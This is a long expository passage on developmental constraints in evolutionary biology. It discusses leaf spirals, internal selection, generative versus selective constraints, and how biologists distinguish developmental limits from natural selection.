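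Stuart Newman and Gerd Müller applied similar reasoning to the origin of animal bodies. In an abstract in the Konrad Lorenz Institute's workshop programme *Biological and Physical Constraints on the Evolution of Form* (2010), Newman pointed out that many of the genes that regulate animal development were already present in single-celled ancestors. He therefore doubted that changes in those genes alone could have produced the new forms. In the same programme, Müller objected that the standard theory explains how traits vary within populations but not how bodily structures originate.

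In *Inherency of Form and Function in Animal Development and Evolution*, Newman (2019) traces layered, hollow and segmented tissues, appendages and branching tubes to the material properties of masses of cells. For example, if two kinds of cells stick together with different strengths, a mixed clump can separate into layers, much as oil separates from water. Newman argues that genes inherited from single-celled ancestors, along with some new ones, produced such physical effects once cells began living in clusters.

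This view still gives genes a large role. *Dynamical Patterning Modules, Biogeneric Materials, and the Evolution of Multicellular Plants* (2018), which extends it to plants, holds that physical forces cannot be considered apart from the cells and molecules they act on. The historical claim is harder to test than the physical one, because experiments on living embryos can show that adhesion separates tissues into layers, but not how much it shaped animals that lived more than 500 million years ago.

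The usual reply is that selection chooses among the forms that physics makes easy. According to Menser, Dennett treats physical and developmental processes as the material on which selection works. Dawkins and Gould, who disagreed about much else, both accepted that Goodwin's mechanisms exist but objected to presenting them as an alternative to selection.

These positions partly concern different steps in evolution. A Turing mechanism can explain why evenly spaced spots arise readily, while selection can explain why leopards have kept them. If the mechanism could produce only a few patterns, physics would explain most of the outcome. But according to the 2021 review of dynamical modules, these mechanisms generate a huge variety of patterns, depending on the size and shape of the tissue. An equivalent system helps to shape both the digits of a mouse and the outer part of a shark's fin, with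 very different results. This evidence supports Goodwin and Newman on where patterns come from, but it also suggests that inherited features of the tissue strongly influence which pattern appears.

Similarity between unrelated organisms also doesn't prove that development produces a form easily. At the 2010 workshop, Michael Habib compared broad-leaved trees, birds and pterosaurs (extinct flying reptiles), which have similar structures for resisting moving air or bending with it. Habib thought that the environment might be responsible, or that genomes might converge on the same shapes more readily than biologists had assumed. In the environmental explanation, physics determines which structures survive a gale, whereas in the Turing example it affects which patterns arise in the first place.

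### Architecture and ancestry

Gould and Lewontin had classified constraints by cause rather than scope. Phyletic constraints come from the accidents of a lineage's history, including past selection. Architectural constraints follow from how a structure is built.

Besides the spandrels of San Marco, their examples include the fan-vaulted ceiling of a Tudor chapel. The ceiling's ribs spread out in fans, inevitably leaving spaces where the fans meet. The builders decorated these spaces alternately with roses and portcullises. They wrote that explaining the ceiling by its decorations would be reasoning like Dr. Pangloss, the character in Voltaire's *Candide* who believes that noses exist to carry spectacles.

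They counted developmental constraints as phyletic, whereas the 1985 paper included general rules of construction among the sources of developmental constraint. Later authors have not settled on one scheme. Menser notes that the pigment bands on shells could count as an architectural constraint (Gould and Lewontin), a "good trick" (Dennett), "order for free" (Kauffman) or a "generic form" (Goodwin). Wagner (2011), in *Genotype networks shed light on evolutionary constraints*, lists physicochemical and developmental causes separately.

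Classifying constraints by cause works better for the amino acids than classifying them by scope. Their single mirror form is as widespread as the effects of the lever, but this constraint is phyletic because it comes from history, not from the laws of construction. Most constraints on actual bodies have both physical and historical causes. The spaces in the chapel are unavoidable only because the builders chose a fan vault, and an organism's ancestry similarly fixes parts of its structure. In palms, physics limits the load that a trunk of a given width can bear, but the lack of a cambium is inherited. A lineage of palms could escape the limit on branching by evolving another way to thicken its trunks, but the trunks would still have to support the weight of every branch.

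## Constraints on form and constraints on adaptation

In 1994 Amundson argued that biologists were using the word "constraint" in two senses and often confusing them. People who study adaptation usually mean a constraint on adaptation, which keeps an organism from being as well adapted as it could otherwise be. Developmental biologists mean a constraint on form, which restricts the forms that development can produce, whatever their fitness. For example, palms seldom branch. This may reflect a constraint on form, but it does not show that palms would do better with branches. A branching palm might catch more light, or a single crown might serve just as well.

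### Constraints in optimality models

Biologists use optimality models to work out how an animal would behave if selection had perfected its behaviour. Amundson draws on *Foraging Theory* (1986), in which the biologists David Stephens and John Krebs divide such a model into three parts. The decision is the choice under study. The currency is a measurable quantity that stands in for fitness. The constraints are whatever limits the animal's options or what it gains from them.

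Stephens (1988), in *Foraging Theory Up, Down, and Sideways*, lists a decision, a currency and constraints for a predator choosing its prey. The decision is how likely the predator is to attack each type of prey it meets, and the currency is its long-term average rate of energy intake. One constraint is that the predator cannot search for prey while handling prey.

Suppose that in every 50 seconds of searching a bird meets one large insect worth 100 joules and five small ones worth 15 joules each. Each insect takes 10 seconds to eat. A bird that eats only large insects gains 100 joules every 60 seconds, or 1.67 joules per second. A bird that eats all of them gains 175 joules every 110 seconds, or 1.59 joules per second, so it would do better to ignore the small ones. If real birds eat everything, the modeller looks for a constraint that the model left out. Perhaps the birds cannot tell the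 two kinds of insect apart. They can then only attack all insects or none, and eating everything is the best they can do.

On this approach, a developmental constraint is one more limit inside the animal. The biologist shows that a trait is worse than it could be and traces the shortfall to a feature of development that cannot change. The trait then counts as optimal within that constraint. Stephens and Krebs concluded that critics of adaptationism depend on adaptationist methods, because without a hypothesis about good design "there would be no basis for postulating any kind of constraint". But almost any behaviour becomes optimal once the modeller adds enough constraints, so each constraint needs its own evidence, such as a test of the birds' eyesight.

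### Constraints found without measuring fitness

Amundson replies that Stephens and Krebs's conclusion is plainly false of constraints on form. Biologists can find these constraints without measuring fitness, as they did with coiled shells. Those who study vertebrate limbs use what they know about how digits grow to work out which digit patterns can and cannot develop. The mathematician J. D. Murray derived the possible coat patterns of mammals from a Turing-type model.

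Clusters of real forms in a morphospace need not be peaks of fitness. Biologists may mistake them for peaks if they are used to Sewall Wright's adaptive landscape, a map on which height represents fitness and selection drives populations uphill. That reading assumes that selection explains the clusters, which Alberch meant to question with his thought experiment about a population without selection.

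A constraint on form can exclude some forms and still allow infinitely many others. Amundson compares it to a universal grammar, the set of rules that some linguists believe all human languages share. Such a grammar would allow infinitely many languages but exclude others, just as the set of even numbers is infinite but doesn't include 7.

A constraint on form may help adaptation. If development makes two parts of the body change together, they can stay matched without selection adjusting each one separately. The link is still a constraint on form, since neither part can change alone. But if constraints are defined as obstacles to adaptation, a link that helps adaptation is not a constraint.

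### Leaf spirals

Amundson's main example is phyllotaxis, the arrangement of leaves around a stem. In many plants each new leaf grows at a roughly constant angle from the one before, so the leaves form a spiral. The most common angle is close to 137.5 degrees, known as the golden angle. It divides a circle into arcs of 137.5 and 222.5 degrees. The whole circle is about 1.618 times the larger arc, which is about 1.618 times the smaller.

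The golden angle is related to the Fibonacci series (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13...), in which each number is the sum of the two before it. The scales of a pine cone often form five spirals in one direction and eight in the other. A large sunflower head may have 89 and 144. Mitchison (1977), in *Phyllotaxis and the Fibonacci Series*, shows that a plant with five and eight spirals must have an angle between about 135 and 138.5 degrees, and that higher Fibonacci numbers bring the angle closer to 137.5.

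Chauncey Wright, an American mathematician and early supporter of Darwin, proposed that the golden angle is adaptive. It is an irrational fraction of a circle, so no leaf grows exactly above another and fully shades it from an overhead sun. The biologist D'Arcy Thompson answered that infinitely many other angles have the same property. Most plants also have low-numbered patterns, in which leaves do line up. At 144 degrees, or two-fifths of a turn, the sixth leaf is directly above the first.

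Mitchison instead explained the spirals by how the stem grows. New leaves form just below its tip. Mitchison assumed that the tip and existing leaves release an inhibitor, and that a new leaf starts at the first spot where the inhibitor's concentration falls below a threshold. This keeps leaves a certain distance apart, so Mitchison could represent them as touching circles on a cylinder.

Leaf 0 is the newest leaf, leaf 1 is the one before it, and so on. In many seedlings the leaves at first alternate between opposite sides of a narrow stem. As the tip widens, there is more room beside leaf 1, and each new leaf forms lower down, until one also touches leaf 2. That leaf has to lie slightly to the left or right, which starts a spiral in that direction.

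The new leaf now touches leaves 1 and 2. As the tip widens further, the new leaf meets a fourth leaf, which completes a parallelogram with these three. Because the leaves are regularly spaced, the fourth leaf's number is the sum of the two contacts' numbers, 1 + 2 = 3. Leaf 3 replaces leaf 1 as a contact, so the contacts are now 2 and 3. They later become 3 and 5, then 5 and 8, following the Fibonacci series because each new contact number is the sum of the previous two. The stem widens about 1.6 times relative to the leaves with each change, so a fourfold increase is enough to get from contacts 1 and 2 to 5 and 8.

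Mitchison had some experimental support for the spacing mechanism. When botanists made a cut that isolated a young leaf from the site of the next one, the next leaf formed closer to the cut, as if the cut had blocked some influence. The pattern did not depend on the exact behaviour of the inhibitor, since it appeared in a computer simulation even when the inhibitor spread so far that many leaves affected each new one. Strauss, Lempe and colleagues (2019) write in *Phyllotaxis* that other models use pressure between leaves or the transport of the plant hormone auxin, but that all of them combine a spacing mechanism with a growing tip.

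Leaves could be regularly spaced at any angle, so the restriction does not follow from geometry alone. It also depends on the plant's early arrangement of leaves. From some other early arrangements, Mitchison's mechanism produces the contacts 1, 3, 4, 7 and 11, and an angle of about 99.5 degrees. Leaves that grow in whorls, with several at the same level, do not follow Fibonacci patterns, as Cooke points out in *Do Fibonacci numbers reveal the involvement of geometrical imperatives or biological interactions*.

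None of this reasoning involves how useful leaves are. In *Phyllotaxis as a Dynamical Self Organizing Process*, Douady and Couder (1996) produced the spiral patterns in a physics experiment by repeating simple rules for where each new element forms. The experiment shows that the patterns can arise where there is no fitness to improve, though it does not prove that plants use the same rules.

### Why Niklas saw no constraint

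In 1988 the botanist Karl Niklas simulated plants that had the same number of leaves and the same total leaf area but different leaf arrangements. The plants intercepted different amounts of sunlight, especially when they grew as rosettes, with their leaves crowded around a very short stem. But Niklas could make up for the lost light by lengthening the stem between leaves, tilting the leaves or changing their shape. He concluded that leaf arrangement is a "limiting factor" and not a developmental constraint in the strict sense.

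Niklas did not think that plants could easily change their leaf arrangement, and he cited evidence that it does not respond to the environment and differs between species in jumps. In Amundson's view, Niklas denied that it was a constraint because he was asking about light capture. Stem length and leaf tilt are not part of the arrangement, and the only reason to group them with it is that they can offset its effects. On Niklas's usage, one of two equally rigid features could count as a constraint and the other not, depending on whether the rest of the plant can compensate. Niklas cited Alberch in support, but Alberch's definition, like the 1985 one, does not mention adaptation.

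Mitchison and Niklas can therefore both be right. The growing tip constrains form because it produces only certain leaf arrangements. This need not constrain adaptation, because plants with different arrangements can intercept equal amounts of light, much as networks with different parameters can reach the same loss. However, equal light does not guarantee equal fitness, because a longer stem takes more material to build, and Niklas's comparison leaves out that material.

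Amundson also overstates the strictness of the constraint in saying that the patterns do not vary within a species. Valladares and Brites (2004), in *Leaf phyllotaxis*, found angles from 100 to 154 degrees within each of four species. Strauss and colleagues report that about a fifth of *Arabidopsis* leaves are at least 15 degrees from the golden angle. Some of this variation may arise as the stem grows, after the leaves have formed, so it does not refute Mitchison's account of the tip. But in the finished plant the restriction looks more like a strong bias than an absolute limit.

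In Valladares and Brites's three-dimensional model, the different angles had no detectable effect on light interception. Placing the leaves in opposite pairs, each at right angles to the next, reduced interception by 40 to 50 per cent. Many plants have this arrangement. If such a plant could not evolve another arrangement or make up for the lost light, its leaf arrangement would be a good candidate for a constraint on adaptation.

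### When a constraint on form has a cost

Amundson argues that a constraint on form is also a constraint on adaptation only if selection would have favoured one of the forbidden forms over the permitted ones, had it arisen. Whether a constraint meets this condition depends on the environment as well as the embryo. Amundson remarks that, from embryology alone, an embryologist can say no more about how well adapted a form is than a climatologist can.

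Novick's *One Kind of Adaptationism* discusses an imaginary animal, devised by the philosopher Tim Lewens, that runs on its hind legs. Longer hind legs would make it faster and longer forelegs would get in the way, but its development lengthens all four legs together. Selection may then produce four long legs, although long hind legs with short forelegs would have been better, so the constraint on form is also a constraint on adaptation. If the animal ran on all fours, the same developmental link might not be a disadvantage.

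Biologists rarely have enough evidence to check this condition, so their expectations depend on how much they think traits matter to fitness in general. Amundson distinguishes three positions:

- Neutralism holds that many traits make no difference to fitness.
- Soft adaptationism holds that every trait has an adaptive value, on which selection acts or would act if there were variants.
- Hard adaptationism adds that selection explains why the traits exist, and that it can overcome any developmental constraint and has done so.

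The table shows what each position predicts about traits that development restricts. The last column refers to Wright's adaptive landscape.

| Position | Traits that development restricts | Where real forms lie on the landscape |
|---|---|---|
| Neutralism | Often cost nothing, because the forbidden forms would have done as well | Often on large flat areas |
| Soft adaptationism, with strong constraints on form | Usually have a cost, because some forbidden form would have done better | Often on slopes, below the peaks |
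| Hard adaptationism | Are rare, and the remaining ones happen to be well adapted | On the peaks |

Neutralism is easy to confuse with the view that drift explains most traits. A neutral trait shared by every member of a species may have spread by drift, or it may be the only form that development produces.

Soft adaptationism is compatible with strong developmental constraints. In fact, Amundson observes that only someone who leans towards soft adaptationism has reason to worry that such constraints make organisms less well adapted. Hard adaptationism is closer to the empirical claim that selection explains most traits. In *Three kinds of adaptationism*, Godfrey-Smith considers this claim the most familiar kind.

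The hard adaptationist argues that almost every constraint on form is a constraint on adaptation, and that selection has overcome the constraints on adaptation. Selection must therefore have overcome almost all constraints on form. Leaf spirals count against the first premise, since a restriction on the angle may reduce a plant's fitness little or not at all. To defend the second, the hard adaptationist has to explain how selection could favour a variant that never arises. The developmental system would have to vary in some other way that let selection change it until the missing form became possible. This may sometimes happen, but a biologist has to show it in each case.

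### Comparing a form that never appears

If development prevents a form from arising, nobody can observe how well it would have done. Amundson thought that comparing it with existing forms would sometimes be simple. For example, immunity to a disease that kills the young would presumably always be an advantage. But four-legged vertebrates have a single bone in the upper limb, and development probably rules out two. Amundson saw little prospect of finding out whether two would have been better, either for all these animals or for some of them.

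Simulation can help where the effect of a form depends on simple physics. Strauss and colleagues modelled rosettes of up to 30 leaves, varying the angle between successive leaves from 0 to 180 degrees in quarter-degree steps, including angles that are rare or unknown in nature. They measured how much leaf area was unshaded under light from directly above. The golden angle was among the best, but several others did equally well, including 99.5 and about 151 degrees, both of which occur in real plants. The worst angles were simple fractions of a circle, such as 120 degrees.

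Being restricted to the golden angle does not reduce the light these rosettes capture. No forbidden angle would have captured more, even without changes in stem length or leaf tilt. But unshaded leaf area is only one part of fitness, and Strauss and colleagues note that too much light can overheat or damage a plant. The simulation is therefore a more convincing test for a constraint on light capture than for a constraint on adaptation as a whole.

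Any such test also depends on which forms the biologist compares. Novick argues that no trait is best without qualification, because every optimality model has to exclude some solutions, such as teleporting instead of running. Measured against an unlimited ideal, every animal would be constrained, so biologists who claim a constraint on adaptation have to name the missing form and specify whether the rest of the organism may adjust. Niklas found a loss of light when the other traits stayed fixed, but none when they could change.

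In 1993, the biologists Hudson Reeve and Paul Sherman proposed imagining, for such cases, that a mutant with the alternative trait arose and competed with the existing form. If the mutant would lose, they considered developmental constraint irrelevant. Novick objects that this dismisses constraints on form by asking a different question. The thought experiment is a reasonable way to look for a constraint on adaptation, and its only weakness there is that the answer may be a guess. But it cannot show that development would ever produce the mutant.

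Novick proposes asking more specifically why a trait evolved rather than other available variants, or why it evolved rather than unavailable ones. Biologists can answer only the first question with a model of selection among existing variants. Some unavailable variants may be absent by chance, while others may be impossible for development to produce.

This last difference matters for Amundson's argument with Dawkins, who listed a lack of suitable variation among the reasons adaptation is imperfect. Dawkins accepted that mammals will never grow wings like an angel's unless their embryos can change in that way. Amundson objects that this treats a variant that development rules out like one that has not turned up yet, which lets biologists keep ignoring how embryos work. A larger population or more time makes a chance absence less likely, but neither helps if development cannot produce the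 variant.

Novick goes further and argues that every defence of adaptationism depends on its explanatory claim, that adaptation is the main question in evolutionary biology. Novick considers that claim indefensible but does not argue for this at length. The distinction between the two kinds of constraint does not depend on whether Novick is right. A biologist who cares mainly about adaptation can reasonably set aside a constraint on form that does not limit adaptation, but cannot conclude that the constraint does not exist.

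In some cases selection and development could each explain the same gap. In Mitchison's model with circular leaves, the common spiral never has an angle below about 128.5 degrees, which rules out 120 degrees. In Strauss and colleagues' rosettes, an angle of 120 degrees causes heavy shading, so selection might well remove such plants if they arose. The absence of 120-degree rosettes would therefore fit either explanation.

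## Generative constraint, selective constraint and internal selection

Biologists call a constraint generative when development seldom or never produces a variant, and selective when the variant arises but selection removes it. For example, if 120-degree rosettes are missing because growing tips never produce them, the constraint is generative, but if they sprout now and then and die out, it is selective.

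Biologists disagree about how to classify the death of an embryo a few days after fertilization. Such a death is much easier to miss than the withering of a badly shaded plant. Because no adult of that form ever appears, someone who studies adults may conclude that development cannot produce it, while someone who finds the dead embryos may conclude that development produced it and selection eliminated it.

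### Richardson and Chipman's classification

Richardson and Chipman (2003), in *Developmental Constraints in a Comparative Framework*, count both generative and selective constraints as developmental, because both affect the processes that shape the embryo. They concede that the line between the two is not always clear. The table lists the subtypes in their classification, with examples mostly from other authors.

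| Kind | Subtype | Why variants are missing or rare | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative | Historical | The inherited way of developing allows only some changes | Palms lack a cambium and seldom branch |
| Generative | Buffering | Feedback in development hides genetic changes | The older row of bristles on Hawaiian flies' feet varies little |
| Generative | Genetic | The genetic system produces some genotypes less often | Neighbouring genes tend to pass to offspring together |
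| Generative | Physical | The egg, the embryo or its surroundings limit what can form | A large yolk changes how an egg divides |
| Selective | Horizontal | One pathway serves many processes, so changing it does widespread damage | Vertebrate embryos resist change at the stage when they look most alike |
| Selective | Vertical | An early change upsets later stages | Without a notochord, the neural tube develops wrongly |
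| Selective | Structural | The form exceeds a physical limit and fails | No elephant has legs as thin as an ant's |
| Selective | Functional | Body systems have to work together | Iguanas seize food with the tongue, so it cannot change freely |

Fusco's genetic example is linkage. Suppose an animal inherited gene variants A and B from its mother and a and b from its father. If the two genes are on different chromosomes, a quarter of the animal's eggs or sperm will combine A with b. If the genes are close together on one chromosome, perhaps only 1 per cent will, even though nothing has died to make the combination rare.

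Physical and structural constraints both involve physics, but they act at different steps of evolution. A hen's egg has so much yolk that only a small disc on its surface divides into cells, and the whole chick has to start from that disc. The yolk therefore affects what the embryo can produce. Elephants, by contrast, need thick legs to survive. If an animal doubles in every dimension, its weight increases eightfold but the cross-section of its legs only fourfold, so each square centimetre of leg carries twice the load. Even if an elephant embryo could grow very thin legs, they would break.

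Horizontal and vertical constraints are hard to separate in practice. In 2018 Galis gave a horizontal explanation for the stability of the stage at which related embryos look most alike, attributing it to interactions throughout the embryo, which spread the effects of any disturbance. But in *Evolvability of body plans* (2023), Galis also describes strong constraints on early organogenesis, when organs begin to form. A change then can damage many parts at once, as well as everything that later develops from them.

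Richardson and Chipman treat a claim about constraint as a claim about how often a particular change from the ancestral condition evolves in a lineage. The same change can therefore be constrained in one group and evolve easily in another. For example, whales and two groups of extinct marine reptiles evolved extra finger bones, but most four-limbed animals have not.

Amundson points out that selection restrains drift by removing variants that would otherwise spread by chance. Some biologists also use "selective constraint" for this effect, which need not involve embryos.

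### Whyte's case for internal selection

Internal selection is selection on a trait because of how it fits with the organism's other traits, largely regardless of the environment. For example, an embryo may die because its parts do not work together, rather than because of predators, climate or disease, which are the usual causes in textbook examples of selection.

Lancelot Law Whyte, a Scottish physicist and philosopher, argued for the importance of internal selection in the 1960s. In *Internal Factors in Evolution* he called it "developmental selection" and noted that biologists had known since the 1930s that harmful mutations kill embryos. Few had asked what this meant for evolution in general, but the geneticist Helen Spurway suggested in 1949 that each group of organisms has its own range of possible mutations, which limits how the group can evolve. Ten years later, Haldane argued that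 a species' prospects may depend less on how readily its genes mutate than on how its embryos develop.

According to Whyte, a mutated genome must meet two requirements before the environment matters. It must satisfy the "coordinative conditions", general rules for how the parts and processes of any living thing fit together. It must also be similar enough to the previous genome for the organism to make the transition. Whyte compared an organism to one solution of a set of equations, and a successful mutation to a move to a nearby solution, but considered the analogy "probably incorrect".

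Whyte contrasted developmental selection with ordinary selection, which shows up in the statistics of populations, sometimes over millions of years, and can't be repeated. Developmental selection acts on single individuals, usually early and in an all-or-nothing way, and can continue in an environment that never changes. Researchers can repeat it, because the same lethal mutation will kill another embryo.

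Whyte inferred from this that an organism's construction restricts the evolutionary paths open to its descendants. If badly coordinated embryos die, the mutations carried by the survivors are not a random sample of those that occurred. This argument for a restriction is sound, but it does not show that the survivors are better suited to their surroundings, since a well-coordinated animal can still be the wrong colour for its habitat.

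Whyte expected critics to object that internal and external causes interact too closely for anyone to separate them. Whyte replied that every science isolates some causes from others, and that biologists could already do so where an embryo develops in a protected phase. Whyte answered the objection that there was little evidence mainly by predicting that, within a generation, researchers would produce chosen mutations and watch which embryos failed. Researchers can now do this, but they have not found a general set of coordinative conditions of the kind Whyte expected.

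Whyte's developmental selection also included a genome's influence on which mutations occur. Whyte thought the two effects too hard to separate and grouped them together "for the present", but they belong to different steps of evolution. The genetic code can make a mutation to isoleucine more likely than one to valine without any organism dying.

### Burden and entrenchment

Later authors tried to explain which changes would fail. The Austrian zoologist Rupert Riedl published a book on the subject in German in 1975, which appeared in English as *Order in Living Organisms* in 1978. Günter Wagner's *Rupert Riedl and the re-synthesis of Development and Evolution* describes the book as a reaction to the Synthesis and its emphasis on external causes. Riedl argued that a feature becomes harder to change as more features come to depend on it, and called this dependence its "burden".

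Riegler (2008), in *Natural or Internal Selection?*, gives Riedl's examples of burden. The notochord, the skeleton along the body's axis and the nerve supply of the limbs carry a heavy burden because much else depends on them, and nearly all later descendants keep them. Little else depends on the shape of an antelope's horns or a peacock's feathers, which vary widely. Riedl also compared internal selection to inspection in a factory, since it would be disastrous for a car maker to rely on customers to find out whether the engine was installed properly.

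Nuño de la Rosa's *Translating Riedl* gives two main reasons why Riedl's ideas spread slowly. The parts of his theory were so closely connected that biologists could not easily adopt one without the rest, and orthodox neo-Darwinians dismissed its approach to form as incompatible with the Synthesis.

Wimsatt and Schank (2004), in *Generative Entrenchment, Modularity and Evolvability*, express a similar idea with a diagram. Each part or process of a developing organism is a point, and an arrow runs from it to every other point it affects. The more points one can reach from a part by following the arrows, the greater that part's generative entrenchment. In their simplest models, the chance that a change is an improvement falls exponentially with the number of points downstream. Suppose, for example, that each dependent part has a 90 per cent chance of still working after the change. The chance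 that all of them work is 35 per cent with 10 dependent parts and about 0.5 per cent with 50.

Wimsatt and Schank tested the idea by modifying one of Kauffman's simulations. Kauffman had used populations of 100 gene circuits, each with 20 genes and 20 connections that all mattered equally to fitness. After 1,000 generations of mutation and selection, random connections had replaced about 45 per cent of the original good ones, and Kauffman concluded that selection could not maintain the detailed wiring of a large gene network. Wimsatt and Schank made the loss of a connection reduce fitness more if more genes lay downstream of it. The circuits again lost about half of their good connections, but nearly all the lost connections had few genes downstream.

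The important connections lasted because selection removed circuits that had lost them, not because the connections mutated less often. Despite its name, generative entrenchment therefore leads to a selective constraint.

It also suggests that the earliest stages of development should vary least, but some amphibians, sea squirts and sea urchins differ from their relatives more in early stages than the idea would predict. Wimsatt and Schank suspect that their models are too simple. The models do not deal adequately with duplicate genes and back-up processes, which can reduce the number of parts that depend on any one component.

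Burden and entrenchment are easiest to see in an embryo, but adult organs also depend on one another. Schwenk and Wagner (2001), in *Function and the Evolution of Phenotypic Stability*, describe groups of traits that must work together, such as those an animal uses to feed. Selection acts on each trait according to what it contributes to the group. This kind of selection, they write, "travels with the organism wherever it goes", so it can keep a form stable while the environment changes. A trait may also have two functions and be unable to perform both perfectly. If other traits depend on it, this compromise can keep the whole system from changing. However, they warn that a stable pattern among species is not by itself evidence for this process.

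### The notochord's signal

*The logic of monsters* (Cao, Garai and colleagues, 2024) gives a clear case of internal selection. In vertebrate embryos, the notochord releases the protein Sonic hedgehog. The neural tube, which becomes the brain and spinal cord, needs this signal to form its floor plate, a strip of cells along its underside, and to pattern its lower part correctly. The somites, blocks of tissue on either side that give rise to muscle and vertebrae, need it too.

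If a mutation makes the signal too weak, the neural tube develops without its proper pattern, and the animal dies before maturity without passing the mutation on. This would very likely happen in any environment. Cao and colleagues conclude that internal selection most likely keeps the signal at a working level in vertebrate populations.

The zoologist Wallace Arthur, who revived the idea of internal selection in 1997, expected the fitness differences involved to stay roughly the same across a wide range of environments. For example, an embryo without a working Sonic hedgehog signal does badly everywhere. In peppered moths, by contrast, the advantage depends on where the moths live, because dark moths survive better on sooty trees and pale moths on clean ones.

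The notochord example undermines a common way of dividing the causes of evolution. In a 1989 paper on malformed animals, Alberch attributed order in evolution both to the internal dynamics of development and to natural selection, which he tied to the relation between organism and environment. In the notochord case, the cause of death is internal, but the process is still selection because variants arise and differ in survival. External conditions can also affect which variants arise. In many turtle species, for instance, eggs in a cool nest develop only into males, without any female embryos dying.

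This is a problem for Alberch's use of malformations. Two-headed vertebrates occasionally appear, but three-headed ones seemingly never do. Alberch took such patterns as evidence of limits on what development can produce. Cao and colleagues reply that the malformed animals on record had to survive long enough for someone to notice them, and that others may have died in development while too small to see. Cao and colleagues therefore propose adding time to morphospace, so that it includes courses of development that end early.

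Laboratory models of embryos give some evidence of such courses. Researchers have grown mouse stem cells into structures that resemble an embryo's trunk, with somites and a neural tube but no notochord. The neural tube develops too much of the pattern that belongs on its upper side, which Cao and colleagues think may limit how far the cells can specialize. Cells can thus begin to build a trunk without a notochord, at least in a dish, even if no animal could live with such a trunk.

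### Where Fusco draws the line

Fusco places the boundary between introducing variants and sorting them at the moment a new individual starts to develop, for example from a fertilized egg. Anything that happens to it afterwards counts as sorting, even death within hours.

Fusco therefore proposes a narrower term, "reproductive constraint", for a bias that affects which new courses of development can begin. The bias may come from how parents pass on genes and the contents of the egg, or from the rules by which genes, cells and tissues interact. In the extreme case, the population cannot produce any egg that will develop in a certain way.

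One of Fusco's examples is a mutation in fruit flies that deletes the Bithorax complex, a group of genes that make the rear segments of the body different from one another. The embryo is normal as far as the second segment of the thorax, but then repeats that segment all the way to the end and never hatches. Someone studying adults could call this a developmental constraint, since no adult flies have legs on the abdomen, while someone studying embryos could call it internal selection, since the mutant existed and died. Fusco says both are right under the usual definitions, because internal selection describes the cause and constraint describes the consequence. However, this example is not a reproductive constraint, because the mutant began to develop.

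The 1985 definition permits both descriptions because it refers to the production of variant phenotypes without specifying an age. If only adult forms count as phenotypes, an early death limits production, but if an embryo also has a phenotype, production has already taken place before the embryo dies. Fusco prefers the second reading and objects to treating early life as mere preparation for the organism that selection later acts on.

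The resulting scheme has four categories:

- Reproductive constraints affect which courses of development begin.
- Drift sorts existing individuals at random.
- Environment-dependent selection sorts them according to how well their features suit their surroundings.
- Largely environment-independent selection sorts them according to how well their parts work together. It includes internal selection and those "developmental constraints" that are really early deaths.

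Most of Richardson and Chipman's selective constraints belong in the last category. Structural constraints may not, because legs too thin to support a large animal on land might not harm it in water.

Fusco keeps the name "internal selection" but denies that anything inside an organism does the selecting. How well an organism's parts work together is a feature that affects its survival, as colour is in a peppered moth, and it would be circular to treat the moth's colour as the cause that selects it. Fusco also accepts that selection can act as a constraint in a looser sense. Caterpillars that die in their first stage are not available for selection in the second, so "selection constrains selection". This constraint acts within a single lifetime, whereas a limit on which embryos can begin may have taken many generations to evolve.

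The boundary between production bias and sorting still depends on the level a biologist considers. Fusco lists meiotic drive, in which one variant of a gene gets into more than the expected half of an animal's offspring, among the biases on production. In some species the favoured variant does this by disabling sperm that carry its rival, which is sorting at the level of sperm but, at the level of offspring, a bias in which individuals begin to develop.

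### Whether selection explains every constraint

If many constraints turn out to result from embryos dying early, generative constraints may seem to have little left to explain. Reeve and Sherman came close to this view in 1993, after noticing that selection maintains many of the features the critics used as examples. They called a phenotype developmentally constrained when the alternatives would have lower fitness because producing them would seriously disrupt development. The strength of the notochord's signal fits this definition, but the absence of a fast-growing, open shell in the three-gene example does not, because no genotype produces that shell and so no embryo dies.

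Shanahan (2008), in *Why Don't Zebras Have Machine Guns?*, goes further and rejects the contrast that Gould and Lewontin drew between selection and constraints. Shanahan argues that ordinary selection is a simpler explanation for the effects that biologists attribute to non-selective constraints. On this view, biologists may still speak of developmental constraints as a convenient shorthand, but should not treat them as a separate set of causes.

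The appeal to simplicity is persuasive where embryologists have found the failed variants, because no other explanation is needed, but less so where they have found none. Selection cannot introduce a variant, so every theory of evolution already includes a process that does, and supposing that this process has limits adds no new kind of cause. To explain a missing form by selection, a biologist has to assume that the form once arose, which is also a claim about development and needs its own evidence.

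Cao and colleagues accept much of the case for selection. Critics of adaptationism had argued that genes mutate constantly and in every possible way, so limits on form must come from development. But when a mutation kills an embryo by disrupting its development, that is internal selection, and Cao and colleagues allow that many apparent constraints, perhaps most, are of this kind. They still reject Reeve and Sherman's definition as too narrow, because it leaves out limits on what development can produce. These limits concern forms that scientists can imagine but that no embryo develops, so selection has no variants to remove. Cao and colleagues picture Wright's adaptive landscape as covering only the part of morphospace that development can reach, so selection can move a population around within that area but not outside it.

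The distinction also affects how a lineage could evolve. If embryos with a certain variant keep arising and dying, a second mutation that repairs the damage might let one survive. If the variant never arises, development has to change before it can appear.

But internal selection is easy to mistake for a limit on production, because either can leave the same variants missing in every environment. Comparing populations from different habitats may fail to distinguish them, so biologists have to look for the variant early in development. As Cao and colleagues acknowledge, a limit on production is harder to establish than internal selection. A single three-headed embryo, however early it died, would show that vertebrate development can produce one, but a long search that found none could have started after such embryos had died.

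## How generative and selective constraints are told apart

How common a form is among adults depends on how often development produces it and how many of those embryos survive. Suppose 10 per cent of a snail's embryos begin to coil to the left but only 1 in 100 of these survives, while 1 embryo in 1,000 never coils but survives. If ordinary embryos usually survive too, left-coiling adults and uncoiled adults will each make up about 1 in 1,000 of the population. Counting adults would therefore not show that left-coiling snails are rare because of selection, while uncoiled ones are rare because development seldom produces them.

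### Four kinds of evidence

Maynard Smith and colleagues proposed four kinds of evidence for distinguishing selection from developmental constraint. They considered none of them foolproof.

| Evidence | Points to selection if | Points to development if |
|---|---|---|
| A prediction, made in advance, of the best form | Real organisms match it closely | Real organisms miss it in a way that fits how they grow |
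| Survival and reproduction of individuals that differ | Unusual individuals do worse | Unusual individuals do equally well but stay rare |
| Heritable variation in the trait | Variation is plentiful, but the trait stays the same | There is none |
| Comparison of species | Form follows way of life, whatever the ancestry | Form follows ancestry, whatever the way of life |

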